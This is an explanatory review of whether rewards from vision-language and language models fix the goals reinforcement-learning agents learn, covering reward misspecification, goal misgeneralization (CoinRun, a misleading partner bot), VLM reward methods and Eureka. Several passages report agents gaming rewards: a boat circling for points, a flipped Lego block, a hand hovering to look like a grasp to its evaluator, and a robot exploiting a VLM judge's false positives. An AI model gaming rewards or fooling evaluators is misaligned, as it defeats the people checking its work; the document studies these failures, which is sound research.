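# Do rewards from pretrained models fix the goals agents learn, or only the rewards they are trained on?

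## What are the two claims, and how do they differ?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program called the agent learns by trial and error from a numerical score. At each step the agent observes its surroundings and acts, and a rule called the reward function returns a number, the reward. The agent learns a policy, which is a function that maps what it observes to what it does. Today the policy is usually a neural network, and the training algorithm adjusts it so that actions followed by more reward become more likely.

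The designer of such an agent has an intended goal, which is the outcome they want, such as a stacked pair of blocks or a finished race. The designer can shape the policy only indirectly, through the reward function and the training distribution, which consists of the situations chosen for the agent to practise in. After training comes deployment, when the agent acts in situations that may differ from those it practised in. Situations that were very rare or absent in training are off-distribution. Learning has usually stopped by deployment, so the reward function no longer affects the policy. It could score a new situation correctly without changing what the agent does there.

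People have traditionally written reward functions by hand, as formulas over positions, distances and points. An agent with many goals needs many such formulas, and *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (Baumli, Baveja and colleagues, 2023) names this as a key limit on building generalist agents. The paper instead takes rewards from vision-language models, which learn from images and text together and can judge whether an image fits a description. Language models can also supply rewards, by comparing pieces of behaviour or by writing the reward code. All of these are pretrained rewards, because the models that produce them have already learned from general text or images.

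The first claim is that rewards from pretrained models represent the designer's intent more accurately than hand-written formulas do. The second is that agents trained on these rewards learn to pursue the intended goal even in situations unlike those they were trained in.

The first claim is about the reward function. The method in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) depends on a short text description yielding a reward that "captures what a human intends the agent to do". According to the paper, the reward will be wrong if the description leaves out too much of the intent or the model generalizes poorly, and the risk is greater for tasks that are hard to describe in a single prompt. Baumli and colleagues found that larger vision-language models gave more accurate rewards, which in turn produced more capable agents. The second claim is about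 which goal the agent pursues when its surroundings change. Greater capability does not show that this goal is the right one, because a more capable agent can also pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

Each claim can therefore be false in a different way, and researchers have documented both kinds of failure, mostly in video games and toy simulations.

### A wrong reward

Outer misspecification occurs when the reward function itself favours behaviour the designer did not want. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would take the goal to be finishing the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal. Their agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could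 turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

The CoastRunners researchers used a score that somebody else had designed, but a reward written for the task can go wrong in the same way. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a Lego task in which the agent was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. The reward was the height of the red block's bottom face while the agent was not touching the block. The agent raised that face by flipping the red block over instead of stacking it. A fuller reward would also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Such conditions are easy to forget because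 nobody would think of them as part of the request.

Pretrained rewards are meant to close this gap, since a model trained on many pictures and captions might supply the unstated conditions. In a 2016 post, OpenAI suggested something similar, which was to train on many similar games and infer a "common sense" reward function. That function would prioritize finishing the race because racing games typically have that goal. OpenAI also warned that this extrapolation could be faulty. Krakovna and colleagues describe one failure of a learned reward, in which a simulated hand trained from human feedback to grasp an object instead hovered between the camera and the object, so that it looked to the evaluator like a grasp.

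In all these cases, the agent scored well on the reward it was given. The reward was flawed, and a better one would have removed the incentive for the unwanted behavior.

### A right reward and a wrong goal

CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, and nothing else gives a reward. A program generates the levels, so the agent cannot succeed by memorizing a few of them. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. In every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. They then tested the agents with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still jumped and dodged competently, but they generally ignored the coin and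 ran to the end of the level.

This reward was correct. The agent received it only for getting the coin, and would have received just as much for a coin in the middle of a level. In training, though, "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. "Go right" is a proxy goal, meaning one that earns about the same reward as the intended goal in training but diverges from it elsewhere. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the reward was right in training but the agent competently pursues a different goal in new situations. Langosco and colleagues point out that this differs in practice from misspecification, where an agent that exploits a bad reward scores highly on it. An agent that has misgeneralized its goal scores poorly on the reward that trained it.

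With the reward function unchanged, the agents went for the coin far more often at test time when just 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins. Further randomization helped more.

An agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes run into it, so the team also estimated how often an agent would run through an invisible coin. Their agents missed the real coin less often than that baseline predicts, which suggests that the coin had a small influence on them. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm, ten random seeds and 1,000 test episodes for each trained agent. Their agents earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. The two groups differ slightly on whether the coin had any influence, but they agree on the main result. Shah and colleagues also found that varying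 the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of the level during training was enough for agents to find coins anywhere.

The exact proxy goal the agents had learned is harder to identify. Running right and running to the end wall look identical in an ordinary level, so Langosco and colleagues built levels in which the agent could pass through the end wall. It went through all 114 times that it reached the wall, which fits "move right" better than "go to the wall". The critic, the part of the agent that estimates future reward and guides learning, had learned a different proxy from the policy, though both were trained with the same correct reward function. The critic's estimates peaked just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them.

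A similar ambiguity between colour and shape arose in a maze game. Langosco and colleagues rewarded agents for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then offered them a choice between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. The agents chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Whether that is an error depends on whether the designer meant "the line" or "the yellow thing", and the training reward did not distinguish between the two. The instruction "go to the line" does, but a vision-language model that scored agents on it would have given the same rewards in those training mazes, where the line was always yellow.

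The second 2022 paper, by Shah and colleagues, examines an existing agent, MEDAL-ADR, that nobody designed to fail. The agent must visit coloured spheres in a simulated three-dimensional world, in an order that is random in each episode. It gains reward for visiting the correct next sphere and loses reward for visiting a wrong one. During training, a partner bot that visited the spheres in the correct order was sometimes present, and the agent learned to follow it and to remember the order after it had gone. The agent was never rewarded for the following itself. At test time, Shah and colleagues replaced the helpful bot with one that always went to a wrong sphere. The agent still followed it, was penalised repeatedly, and did far worse than a policy acting at random.

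This case is more troubling than CoinRun because the agent's observations included its past reward. It had evidence throughout that following its partner was a mistake, and in principle it could have stopped and explored. Shah and colleagues contrast this with a case where the agent simply broke down. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. Doing nothing or acting randomly would usually have earned 0 or 1, much more than the agent earned by competently following the bad partner.

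Worries of this kind had circulated in informal writing since at least 2016, but experimental evidence began with the two 2022 papers, and Langosco and colleagues describe theirs as the first empirical demonstrations. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), still uses the coin example to explain goal misgeneralization. Its description of the agent as having gone to the coin's original location is a slight simplification, given the result with the permeable wall.

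### What it means to have a goal

Both papers define what it means for an agent to "pursue" a goal in terms of behaviour, but their definitions differ slightly.

For Langosco and colleagues, a policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns low reward in the new environment and its behaviour there looks goal-directed. To make the second condition precise they compare two explanations of a trajectory τ, the record of what the policy did. One is that an agent optimizing some reward function R produced it. The other is that a device did, meaning a fixed rule with no goal. The probability under the first explanation is an average over possible reward functions, each with a prior weight η(R):

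P(τ | agent) = Σ η(R) · P(τ | R), summed over R

P(τ | device) is the same kind of average, taken over possible devices. The behaviour counts as goal-directed if P(τ | agent) exceeds P(τ | device) on average over the test trajectories. The team calculated both in a small grid world. Paths that led efficiently to the goal's former location had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent, while paths that imitated a policy lost outside its memorized route had a probability of 0.0674. The team concedes that beyond toy cases the calculation quickly becomes intractable and a useful prior over goals is hard to write down. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that the definition doesn't specify what counts as low reward.

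Shah and colleagues call a model capable of a task in some setting if people can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with teaching it from scratch. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if an observer can view that behaviour, without any tuning, as doing the task well. For goal misgeneralization to occur, the model must be capable of the intended goal in the test setting, but its behaviour there must be consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one.

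The two definitions differ on whether the agent must be capable of achieving the intended goal. Suppose a test level put the coin on a ledge that the agent could reach only with a jump it never learned, and the agent ran past it to the end. Langosco and colleagues' definition would count this as goal misgeneralization, since the reward is low and the running looks purposeful. Shah and colleagues would call it a failure of capability. Their definition is more useful for testing pretrained rewards, because an agent's failure to get a coin it cannot reach is weak evidence about its goal. It also applies outside reinforcement learning. When Shah and colleagues prompted the language model Gopher with ten worked sums that each had two unknowns, and then gave it "6 + 2", it asked "What's 6?" before answering.

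Neither definition requires the agent to represent its goal internally. Shah and colleagues say so explicitly, and Langosco and colleagues write only of a policy that "appears to optimize a different reward". In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) separately define a stronger notion, in which a policy plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects its behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to certain favoured outcomes. They consider it an open question how far present networks do this. The second claim about pretrained rewards is about what agents do, so it does not depend on the answer.

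*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) offers evidence that "goal" is more than a loose term for erratic habits. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape in small mazes, then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairings in all. Nothing in training had constrained the agents' choices between two objects. Yet a single score per object, fitted to some of the pairings, predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73 per cent of the held-out pairings. The agents were tiny and their world was deliberately simple, but their choices outside the training distribution were orderly enough to describe as preferences.

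### Four combinations

Shah and colleagues distinguish the objective the designer intends, the one built into the system, and the one that best describes the system's behaviour. A gap between the first two is outer misalignment, and a gap between the last two is inner misalignment. The reward and the learned goal can each be right or wrong, so there are four combinations.

| | The agent pursues the intended goal | The agent pursues another goal |
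|---|---|---|
| **The reward is right** | CoinRun, with coins in varied places during training | CoinRun, with the coin always at the far right; the misleading partner |
| **The reward is wrong** | A flawed reward whose loophole the agent never finds | The boat in the lagoon; the flipped Lego block |

The case in the bottom left cell is probably common, though it looks odd. Krakovna and colleagues observe that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a poorer one misses, leaving the poorer one closer to what the designer wanted. Good behaviour is therefore weak evidence of a good reward, and a reward that worked well for one agent may fail for a stronger one.

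Testing the first claim requires comparing rewards with whether the behaviour actually succeeded. One measures how well the pretrained reward separates success from failure across a wide range of behaviour, then does the same for a hand-written formula. The range should include whatever a strong agent discovers when it optimizes hard against the reward, a test that *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* leaves to future work. How the agent later behaves in unfamiliar surroundings is not evidence for or against this claim.

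The second claim requires more than an accurate reward. It has to be tested in distinguishing situations, where pursuing the proxy goal and pursuing the intended goal lead to different reward, and where the agent is able to achieve the intended goal. Success on levels like the training levels is not evidence for the claim, because an agent that runs to the right succeeds on those too. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity, meaning that two goals produce the same behaviour in training and different behaviour outside it, even if every label the system received was correct.

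The most informative experiment would train two sets of agents on the same levels, one with an exact programmed reward and one with a pretrained reward, and then move the coin. If both sets run past it, the pretrained reward has added nothing to the learned goal. Both sets would also need the same earlier training, because agents with the same final reward can end up with different goals. Brown and Young found that agents first trained to seek one object kept some preference for its features after a second stage of training on another.

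Outside games, it can be hard to tell whether a failure comes from a wrong reward or from goal misgeneralization. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suspect goal misgeneralization, because training may have contained so few harmful questions that giving an informative answer earned as much reward as pursuing the intended goal. But the people who rated answers had instructions to put helpfulness first, and might have preferred the harmful answer had they seen it. In that case the reward was wrong, and a more accurate one might have fixed the problem.

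## How does a vision-language model turn a sentence into a reward, and how accurate is it?

To train an agent on a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", the designer needs a way to turn the sentence and a picture of the agent into a number. Since 2023 researchers have mostly used one of four methods. They measure how similar the picture is to the sentence, convert that similarity into a yes-or-no answer, use a model to choose which of two pictures is closer to the goal, or train a new network to estimate progress. Language models can also write reward code, but that code usually needs access to a simulator's internal variables, while these four methods work from images.

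### Similarity between a frame and a sentence

CLIP, a vision-language model from 2021, has two neural networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other turns a sentence into an embedding of the same length. Training on captioned images made the embeddings of matching pairs point in similar directions and those of mismatched pairs point in different ones. CLIP can therefore compare any sentence with any image, including images it never trained on.

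The method in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* uses this comparison directly as the reward. Rocamonde and colleagues, who wrote the paper, call the method VLM-RM. If g is the embedding of the goal sentence and s is the embedding of the current frame, the reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

R(s) = (g · s) / (‖g‖ ‖s‖)

The reward is 1 when the two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Nothing else in the training algorithm has to change.

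One difficulty is that a frame's embedding reflects everything in the picture, including the background. Rocamonde and colleagues therefore added an optional correction, which uses a baseline sentence describing the scene without the goal, such as "a humanoid robot". Let b be the embedding of that sentence, and scale all the embeddings to length 1. The corrected reward is:

R(s) = 1 − ½ ‖ α · proj(s) + (1 − α) · s − g ‖²

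Here proj(s) is the point closest to s on the line through b and g, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. The formula reduces to the cosine when α is 0. When α is 1, it depends only on the frame's position along the line from baseline to goal.

An invented example with three numbers per embedding shows the effect. Suppose the baseline sentence's embedding is (1, 0, 0), the goal sentence's is (0.8, 0.6, 0), and the third number reflects background clutter.

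| Frame | Embedding | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot kneeling, cluttered background | (0.64, 0.60, 0.48) | 0.872 | 0.967 | 0.999 |
| Robot almost upright, plain background | (0.96, 0.28, 0) | 0.936 | 0.937 | 0.937 |

With the plain cosine, the upright robot gets a higher reward than the kneeling one only because its background is cleaner. With the correction, the kneeling robot gets the higher reward. Setting α to 1 looks best here, but the line between the two sentences' embeddings may miss something relevant about the goal, and Rocamonde and colleagues found that most intermediate values worked better than either extreme.

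Their main test was a humanoid robot in a physics simulator. They wrote one sentence for each of eight poses and trained agents for 10 million steps on the CLIP reward alone, without the correction. One author watched 100 episodes for each pose and counted an episode as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half of it. The robot succeeded in every episode at kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. It succeeded at putting its hands on its hips in 64 per cent of episodes, and never at standing on one leg or crossing its arms. For each pose, the team evaluated the version of the agent with the highest CLIP reward. This would have favoured any version that had found a loophole in the reward, so the five perfect scores are fairly good evidence that the reward worked for those poses.

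The researchers think that standing on one leg may be impossible for this robot because its feet are round. Hands on hips and crossed arms look much like ordinary standing, and the researchers suspect that CLIP could not detect such small differences. The robot failed at all three poses even with the baseline correction. CLIP is also generally weak at judging spatial relations between objects.

The appearance of the scene mattered as much as the pose. In MountainCar, where a car has to reach the top of a hill, the simulator draws the hill and car very simply. The CLIP reward peaked in roughly the right place but was erratic elsewhere, and the researchers could not train a successful agent. When they redrew the hill and car with realistic textures and used the baseline correction, the reward rose smoothly towards the summit, and agents succeeded every time for most values of α. With the simulator's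 original colours, the kneeling humanoid succeeded in 36 per cent of episodes. More realistic textures raised this to 91 per cent, and a better camera angle raised it to 100 per cent. The goal and the sentence had not changed, so a pretrained reward can itself fail off-distribution, when the scene looks too unlike the model's training images.

To study the effect of model size, Rocamonde and colleagues needed a way of grading rewards without training an agent each time. They used EPIC distance, which measures how far two reward functions disagree about what is worth doing. Two rewards can have different scales and still favour exactly the same behaviour, so the method first removes differences that cannot affect the best policy. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two rewards over a chosen set of situations and converts it into a distance:

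D = (1/√2) · √(1 − ρ)

The distance is 0 for perfect agreement, about 0.71 for no correlation, and 1 for perfect disagreement. Rocamonde and colleagues compared the CLIP reward with human labels of which frames showed a kneeling robot. With these labels, the distance is small when CLIP scores the kneeling frames clearly higher than the others.

The distance shrank steadily as the CLIP models grew, but the robot never learned to kneel with the three smaller models and knelt in every episode with the largest. This comparison covers one pose and two training runs per model. It suggests that a more accurate reward may bring no visible benefit until it is good enough for the agent to learn from, and the researchers found that point difficult to predict.

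EPIC distance also depends on the situations compared. The labelled frames came from agents trained with the largest CLIP model. If a smaller model gave high scores to a strange posture that those agents never adopted, the distance would not reflect those scores, although an agent trained with the smaller model might find the posture.

### From a similarity score to a verdict

A similarity score is a matter of degree, and for many tasks the designer wants to know only whether the agent has succeeded. Baumli and colleagues turned CLIP's scores into a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. They compared each frame with the intended goal l and with a list of other goals that were possible in the same environment. A softmax, which converts a set of scores into proportions that add up to 1, then gives the share belonging to the intended goal:

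p = exp(s · l / τ) / Σ exp(s · l′ / τ), summed over every goal l′ on the list

The number τ controls how sharply the formula separates close scores. The agent receives a reward of 1 if p exceeds a threshold β. Suppose that τ is 0.05 and that a frame's similarity is 0.30 to the intended goal and 0.25 and 0.20 to two other goals. The intended goal's share p is then 0.67, so a threshold β of 0.5 gives a reward of 1. The reward also depends on which other goals are in the list. Adding a fourth goal that also scored 0.30 would lower the share to 0.40 and the reward to 0.

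Baumli and colleagues trained agents to find, lift and move objects in a simulated house, and to open apps on a simulated Android phone. The agents received only the CLIP reward, and the researchers checked them against the simulators' true rewards. They found that larger models gave better rewards, across models of 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Describing the goal as "Screenshot of [app] on Android" worked better than "Open [app]", perhaps because captions usually describe what a picture shows and not an action to take.

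As training continued, the CLIP reward and the true reward rose together, with a persistent gap between them because CLIP made errors. Within their training budget, the researchers saw no sign of reward hacking, in which the CLIP reward would have kept rising while the true reward fell. Reward hacking was still possible under their design, because an episode ended as soon as CLIP classified it as a success, so a false positive (a reward for a failure) was worth as much to the agent as a real success.

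### Asking which of two frames is closer

Newer vision-language models can answer questions about images in words. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, found that asking one to compare two frames worked better than asking it to score a single frame between 0 and 1. They took the two frames from the agent's recent experience, asked the model to describe how well each achieved the goal, and then asked which was better. They discarded the pair if the model answered that there was no clear difference.

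They then trained a reward model r on the answers. It is a separate network that gives each frame a number, and it treats the difference between two numbers as the probability that one frame is better than the other:

P(frame 1 is better than frame 0) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₀) + exp(r₁))

The training loss is −log P for the frame the vision-language model chose, averaged over all the pairs. If r₀ is 1 and r₁ is 2, the reward model gives frame 1 a probability of 0.73, so the loss is 0.31 if the vision-language model chose frame 1 and 1.31 if it chose frame 0. Training adjusts r to reduce this loss. Researchers had long used the same loss with human judgments, and Wang and colleagues replaced those judgments with the vision-language model's choices. As the agent improved and reached new situations, they collected more comparisons, updated the reward model and recalculated the rewards for the agent's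 earlier experience.

The method beat direct scoring on all seven tasks, which ranged from balancing a pole to folding cloth. In the drawer-opening task, most of the direct scores were 0, so the reward model trained on them learned to predict 0 everywhere. When comparing two frames, the model gave more correct answers than wrong ones on every task, but it made more mistakes when the frames showed similar progress. The resulting rewards were noisy but usually good enough to learn from.

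For comparison, Wang and colleagues also trained agents on preferences derived from each simulator's hand-written reward. Their own method matched or beat this on six of the seven tasks. It did better on one in which the robot had to sweep a cube into a hole. They suspect that the hand-written reward was at fault, since it included a bonus for grasping the cube, which the task doesn't require. The first claim predicts this kind of advantage. But this is only one task, and of the three they examined closely, it was the only one in which their learned reward did not peak when the goal was closest to being met, with the cube nearest the hole. A better statement of the goal may therefore not fully explain the result.

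In the robot-arm tasks, the researchers also helped the model focus on the objects by making the arm invisible in the images. Zakharov and Whiteson (2025) point out in *GoalLadder* that this removes information that could help identify progress, and they avoided such changes. To limit the influence of any one mistaken answer, their method keeps a list of promising frames and gives each one a rating, like a chess player's, that rises or falls over repeated comparisons. The agent's reward is the negative distance between its current frame and the top-rated frame, measured in an embedding trained on the agent's own images.

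GoalLadder reached an average success rate of about 95 per cent, compared with about 45 per cent for the best competing method. The competitors included Wang and colleagues' method, which received comparisons at the same rate. Since GoalLadder can work with fewer comparisons, some of its advantage may come from efficiency rather than greater tolerance of errors. One weakness is that its reward measures closeness to a particular picture, which may depend on details unrelated to the task.

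### Training a model to predict progress

General vision-language models are trained on relatively little footage of robots succeeding and failing at tasks, so some recent methods train a smaller network on top of a pretrained model to predict progress.

In *ReWiND*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained such a network on videos of successful demonstrations. For frame t of a video with T frames, the target is t/T, so the reward should rise steadily from 0 to 1. When the instruction does not match the video, the target is 0 for every frame. The loss is the squared difference between prediction and target, summed over the frames.

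Demonstrations of success don't show what failure looks like, and an agent in training fails constantly, so the researchers played parts of the videos backwards. For example, they might take a 100-frame video of a robot picking up a cup, keep the first 60 frames, and then play the last 20 of those in reverse, so that the robot seems to lose hold of the cup and retreat. The target reward rises to 0.60 and then falls to 0.40, which teaches the model to lower the reward when the robot loses progress.

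Zhang and colleagues tested the reward model on 17 simulated tasks it had not trained on. They measured how well its reward tracked time in successful videos, since a good reward should increase as the robot gets closer to the goal. They also checked whether it ranked failed, nearly successful and successful attempts in the correct order. They ran the same tests on Video-Language Critic, a model trained to give later frames higher scores, and on Generative Value Learning, which uses Google's Gemini model to estimate progress from shuffled frames.

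| Reward model | Correlation with time in successful videos | Ranking of failed, near-successful and successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| ReWiND | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Video-Language Critic | 0.64 | −0.18 |
| Generative Value Learning | 0.52 | 0.32 |

Video-Language Critic came second on the successful videos but tended to put the attempts in the wrong order. A reward model can therefore look accurate on expert demonstrations but be misleading on the behaviour an agent produces while learning.

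When the team told their network the position of every frame in the video, its reward followed successful demonstrations more closely but became worse at ranking attempts. They think the network had begun to predict rising rewards regardless of what the robot was doing, since elapsed time was a perfect proxy for progress in demonstrations played forward. To prevent this, they marked the position of only the first frame.

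*Rewarding DINO* (Krack, Jülg and colleagues, 2026) trained a small network on hand-written rewards rather than a vision-language model's output. Simulators can calculate detailed rewards from the exact positions of objects, but a real robot has only its cameras. The researchers collected frames from 24 simulated manipulation tasks, along with the simulator's rewards, and trained the network to rank pairs of frames in the same order as those rewards. The pretrained components stayed fixed and supplied only the image and sentence embeddings. The loss is the same pairwise loss that Wang and colleagues used, apart from a constant that adjusts its sharpness.

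On tasks from its training set, the network correctly ranked more than 80 per cent of pairs whose true rewards differed by a moderate amount, and its confidence was a good guide to its accuracy. Rewording the instructions made almost no difference, but changing the task did. The network had trained on opening a drawer, and when the researchers tested it on closing one, its accuracy on pairs fell from 0.93 to 0.51, about what guessing would give. They attribute this to the hand-written reward for closing the drawer, which is mostly either 0 or 1 and so does not match the network's gradual scores. That may not be the full explanation, because their accuracy measure normally leaves out pairs with nearly equal true rewards. The network did better on expert demonstrations, with a rank correlation of 0.72 on the new task, compared with 0.94 on familiar ones.

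This work is useful evidence about whether camera images can replace access to a simulator's internal state, but it cannot support the first claim because the network is trained to reproduce hand-written rewards. If a formula rewards an unnecessary grasp, the network should learn to reward it too.

### How accurate current models are

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extensive benchmark among these studies. It tested 22 vision-language models on 2,831 videos of real robots, covering 14 types of robot and many tasks. Each model rated the robot's progress from 1 to 5. The researchers then calculated the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the model's ratings and labels that people had checked.

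No model did well on all the tasks, and the researchers conclude that general-purpose models do not yet provide reliable rewards in every robotic setting. They then trained two models on about 45,000 rated episodes, and these ranked first and fourth of the 22, ahead of much larger systems. They also used the larger one to train a real robot. Its rewards produced better results than those from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics, but worse results than human rewards.

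Lee and colleagues also trained agents in three simulated tasks, using reward models of varying quality, to test whether this kind of accuracy predicts what agents learn. They found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy on recorded episodes and the agent's eventual success. Agents in these tasks learned faster from models trained to rate progress than from models trained to give a yes-or-no verdict.

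Most robot datasets consist of successes, so the researchers made many of the benchmark's failures artificially. They either changed the instruction paired with a successful video, so that the robot appeared to have done the wrong thing, or cut the video short. These methods are sensible, but they don't produce the failures that an agent produces when it searches for reward, and this limitation matters for the first claim.

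*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) compared several rewards for training simulated robot arms. The RoboReward model did not produce a successful agent on any of the four tasks, while a general-purpose model used as a simple success detector produced some success. This may be because the RoboReward model had learned from real robots and the tasks were simulated. As with CLIP and the untextured hill, a model that is accurate in one visual setting may not be accurate in another.

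A vision-language model's reward is usually less accurate than a hand-written one when a programmer can check success exactly, as in most simulated robot tasks. It is more useful for tasks such as sitting in the lotus position, for which the humanoid simulator has no formula. Those tasks rarely have an exact reward to compare it with, so researchers have to rely on people's judgments of the result.

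### Agents that exploit the judge's errors

Gumbsch and colleagues also documented an agent exploiting a vision-language judge, Qwen3-VL, an open model with 8 billion parameters. At the end of each episode, the model was given a video and the task's official description, and it judged whether the robot had succeeded. In one task, the robot had to fit a nut over a peg. As training went on, the judge marked episodes as successful more and more often, but the robot never completed the task. The pattern held across five training runs. The judge often gave credit too early, for instance when the robot had only picked the nut up.

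This is outer misspecification, like the boat in the lagoon. It also shows that the problem Baumli and colleagues looked for in 2023 and did not find still occurs with a newer, more capable kind of model.

In a task where the robot had to move a can, the researchers tested the judge on clips from three expert demonstrations. It recognized every completed task, but it also reported success in 26.1 per cent of the clips where the task was unfinished. An error rate averaged over recorded behaviour understates how often the reward will be wrong once an agent trains on it, because the agent does not sample situations at random. If the judge consistently rewards holding the can in the air, an agent can learn to do that in every episode, and the effective error rate approaches 100 per cent.

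To fix this, the team had a second vision-language model reword the instruction based on the judge's mistakes on the demonstrations, and kept the new wording if it scored better. They repeated this 100 times. The score was the share of failures correctly rejected plus 0.01 times the share of successes correctly accepted, so avoiding false positives counted far more than catching every success. A false success can teach the agent the wrong behaviour, while a missed one slows it down. In the can task, the final wording reduced false positives on the demonstration clips to zero but missed 31.2 per cent of the successes.

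Agents trained with the rewritten instructions had success rates up to 40 per cent higher in the simulated tasks. On a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, the rewritten instruction worked about as well as a hand-written success check, and the original instruction worked much worse.

Many of the rewritten instructions spell out conditions that a person would take for granted, such as that a mug must be fully under the coffee machine. A pretrained model was supposed to supply these unstated conditions, but here it needed demonstrations of the task, labelled by an expert or by the simulator, before it applied them. Some of the new wording was false. One instruction called a blue stick red, apparently because the judge misread the stick's colour near the robot's gripper, and the wrong description gave more accurate verdicts. So the wording that produced the best reward was not always the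 most faithful description of the designer's goal.

The evidence for the fix is limited because the researchers counted false positives on the same few demonstrations they had used to choose the wording, and expert demonstrations contain few of the odd situations an agent can discover. They warn that the new instructions could fail if visual conditions changed between the demonstrations and training.

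### What the trained policies faced

These experiments provide much more evidence about the rewards than about the goals that agents learned from them. Rocamonde et al. evaluated their policies only in the training environments, and Wang et al. and Gumbsch et al. measured success on the tasks their agents were learning. An agent pursuing a proxy goal could have achieved the same scores.

Baumli and colleagues also tested their agents on goals held out of training. An agent that ignored the instruction would fail this test, but one that had learned some other proxy for the goal could still pass. For example, suppose the object named in the instruction was usually the nearest one. An agent that had learned to go to the nearest object would also do well on new instructions if the rooms followed the same pattern.

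Zhang and colleagues included tasks with much more visual clutter, spatial relationships between objects that required new movements, and unfamiliar wording. But the policies kept training on each new task, with a person reporting when they had succeeded. The results therefore show how quickly an agent can learn with a good reward, not which goal it would have pursued without further training. The policies mostly failed at the new tasks before that training, so their early behaviour tells us little about their goals.

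Krack and colleagues tested the reward model on a shift from opening a drawer to closing it, but they did not test a policy on it. They trained their policies on eight tasks that the reward model had already been trained on, and they included the simulator's success signal in the reward.

A suitable test would be simple to build in several of these simulators. In one task that Gumbsch and colleagues used, a robot has to push a mug under a coffee machine. If the machine were always on the left of the table in training, "push the mug under the machine" and "push the mug to the left" would earn the same reward, even from a judge that made no mistakes. Moving the machine to the right after training, without training the policy further, would distinguish the two goals.

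## Are reward functions written by language models better than those written by people?

A language model can write reward code from a simulator's internal variables, just as a programmer can. Researchers can then train one agent on the human-written reward and another on the model's, and see which does the task better. This is the most direct test of the first claim.

### How Eureka searches for a reward

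*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known system of this kind. It gave GPT-4 a short task description and the part of the simulator's source code that lists its variables, but not the existing reward function. GPT-4 wrote 16 candidate reward functions. Eureka trained an agent on each one with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and scored the agents with a success measure, F, that a person had written for the task.

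The system then kept the reward whose agent had the highest score and gave GPT-4 the values of F and of each term in that reward at several points during training. The prompt included advice to rewrite the whole function if success stayed near zero, and to rescale, rewrite or drop any term that barely changed. In one case, where a robot hand had to turn an object, GPT-4 sharpened the rotation term, changed the formula for the distance between fingertips and object, and added a penalty for spinning too fast.

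GPT-4 then wrote 16 new candidates based on the winner. Ma and colleagues ran five such rounds and repeated the whole search five times, for a total of 400 candidates per task. Finally, they trained five new agents on the best reward. The average score on one group of tasks fell by 28.6 per cent when GPT-4 received only the values of F, without the term-by-term report.

### How the generated rewards compared

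Ma and colleagues tested rewards written by a language model on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. They report that these rewards outperformed those written by experts on 83 per cent of the tasks, with an average normalized improvement of 52 per cent.

Both figures need some explanation. The detailed results are that Eureka matched or beat the human reward on all nine tasks in one benchmark and on 15 of 20 in another. That is 24 of 29, or 83 per cent, so the headline figure seems to count ties as wins. The 52 per cent comes from a score that compares three agents:

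score = (F with the generated reward − F when trained on F itself) / |F with the human reward − F when trained on F itself|

If an agent trained directly on F scores 10, one trained on the human reward scores 20, and one trained on the generated reward scores 30, the normalized score is 2. A score of 1 means the generated reward was as good as the human one. A few tasks had extremely high scores, so the team limited each score to between 0 and 3 before averaging, and the size of the average depends partly on that limit.

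Most of the generated rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones, and a few correlated negatively but worked much better than the human ones. When the team started the search from a human-written reward, the result beat both the original and Eureka's usual output. They suggest that people usually know which variables matter but are less skilled at combining them into a reward an algorithm can learn from.

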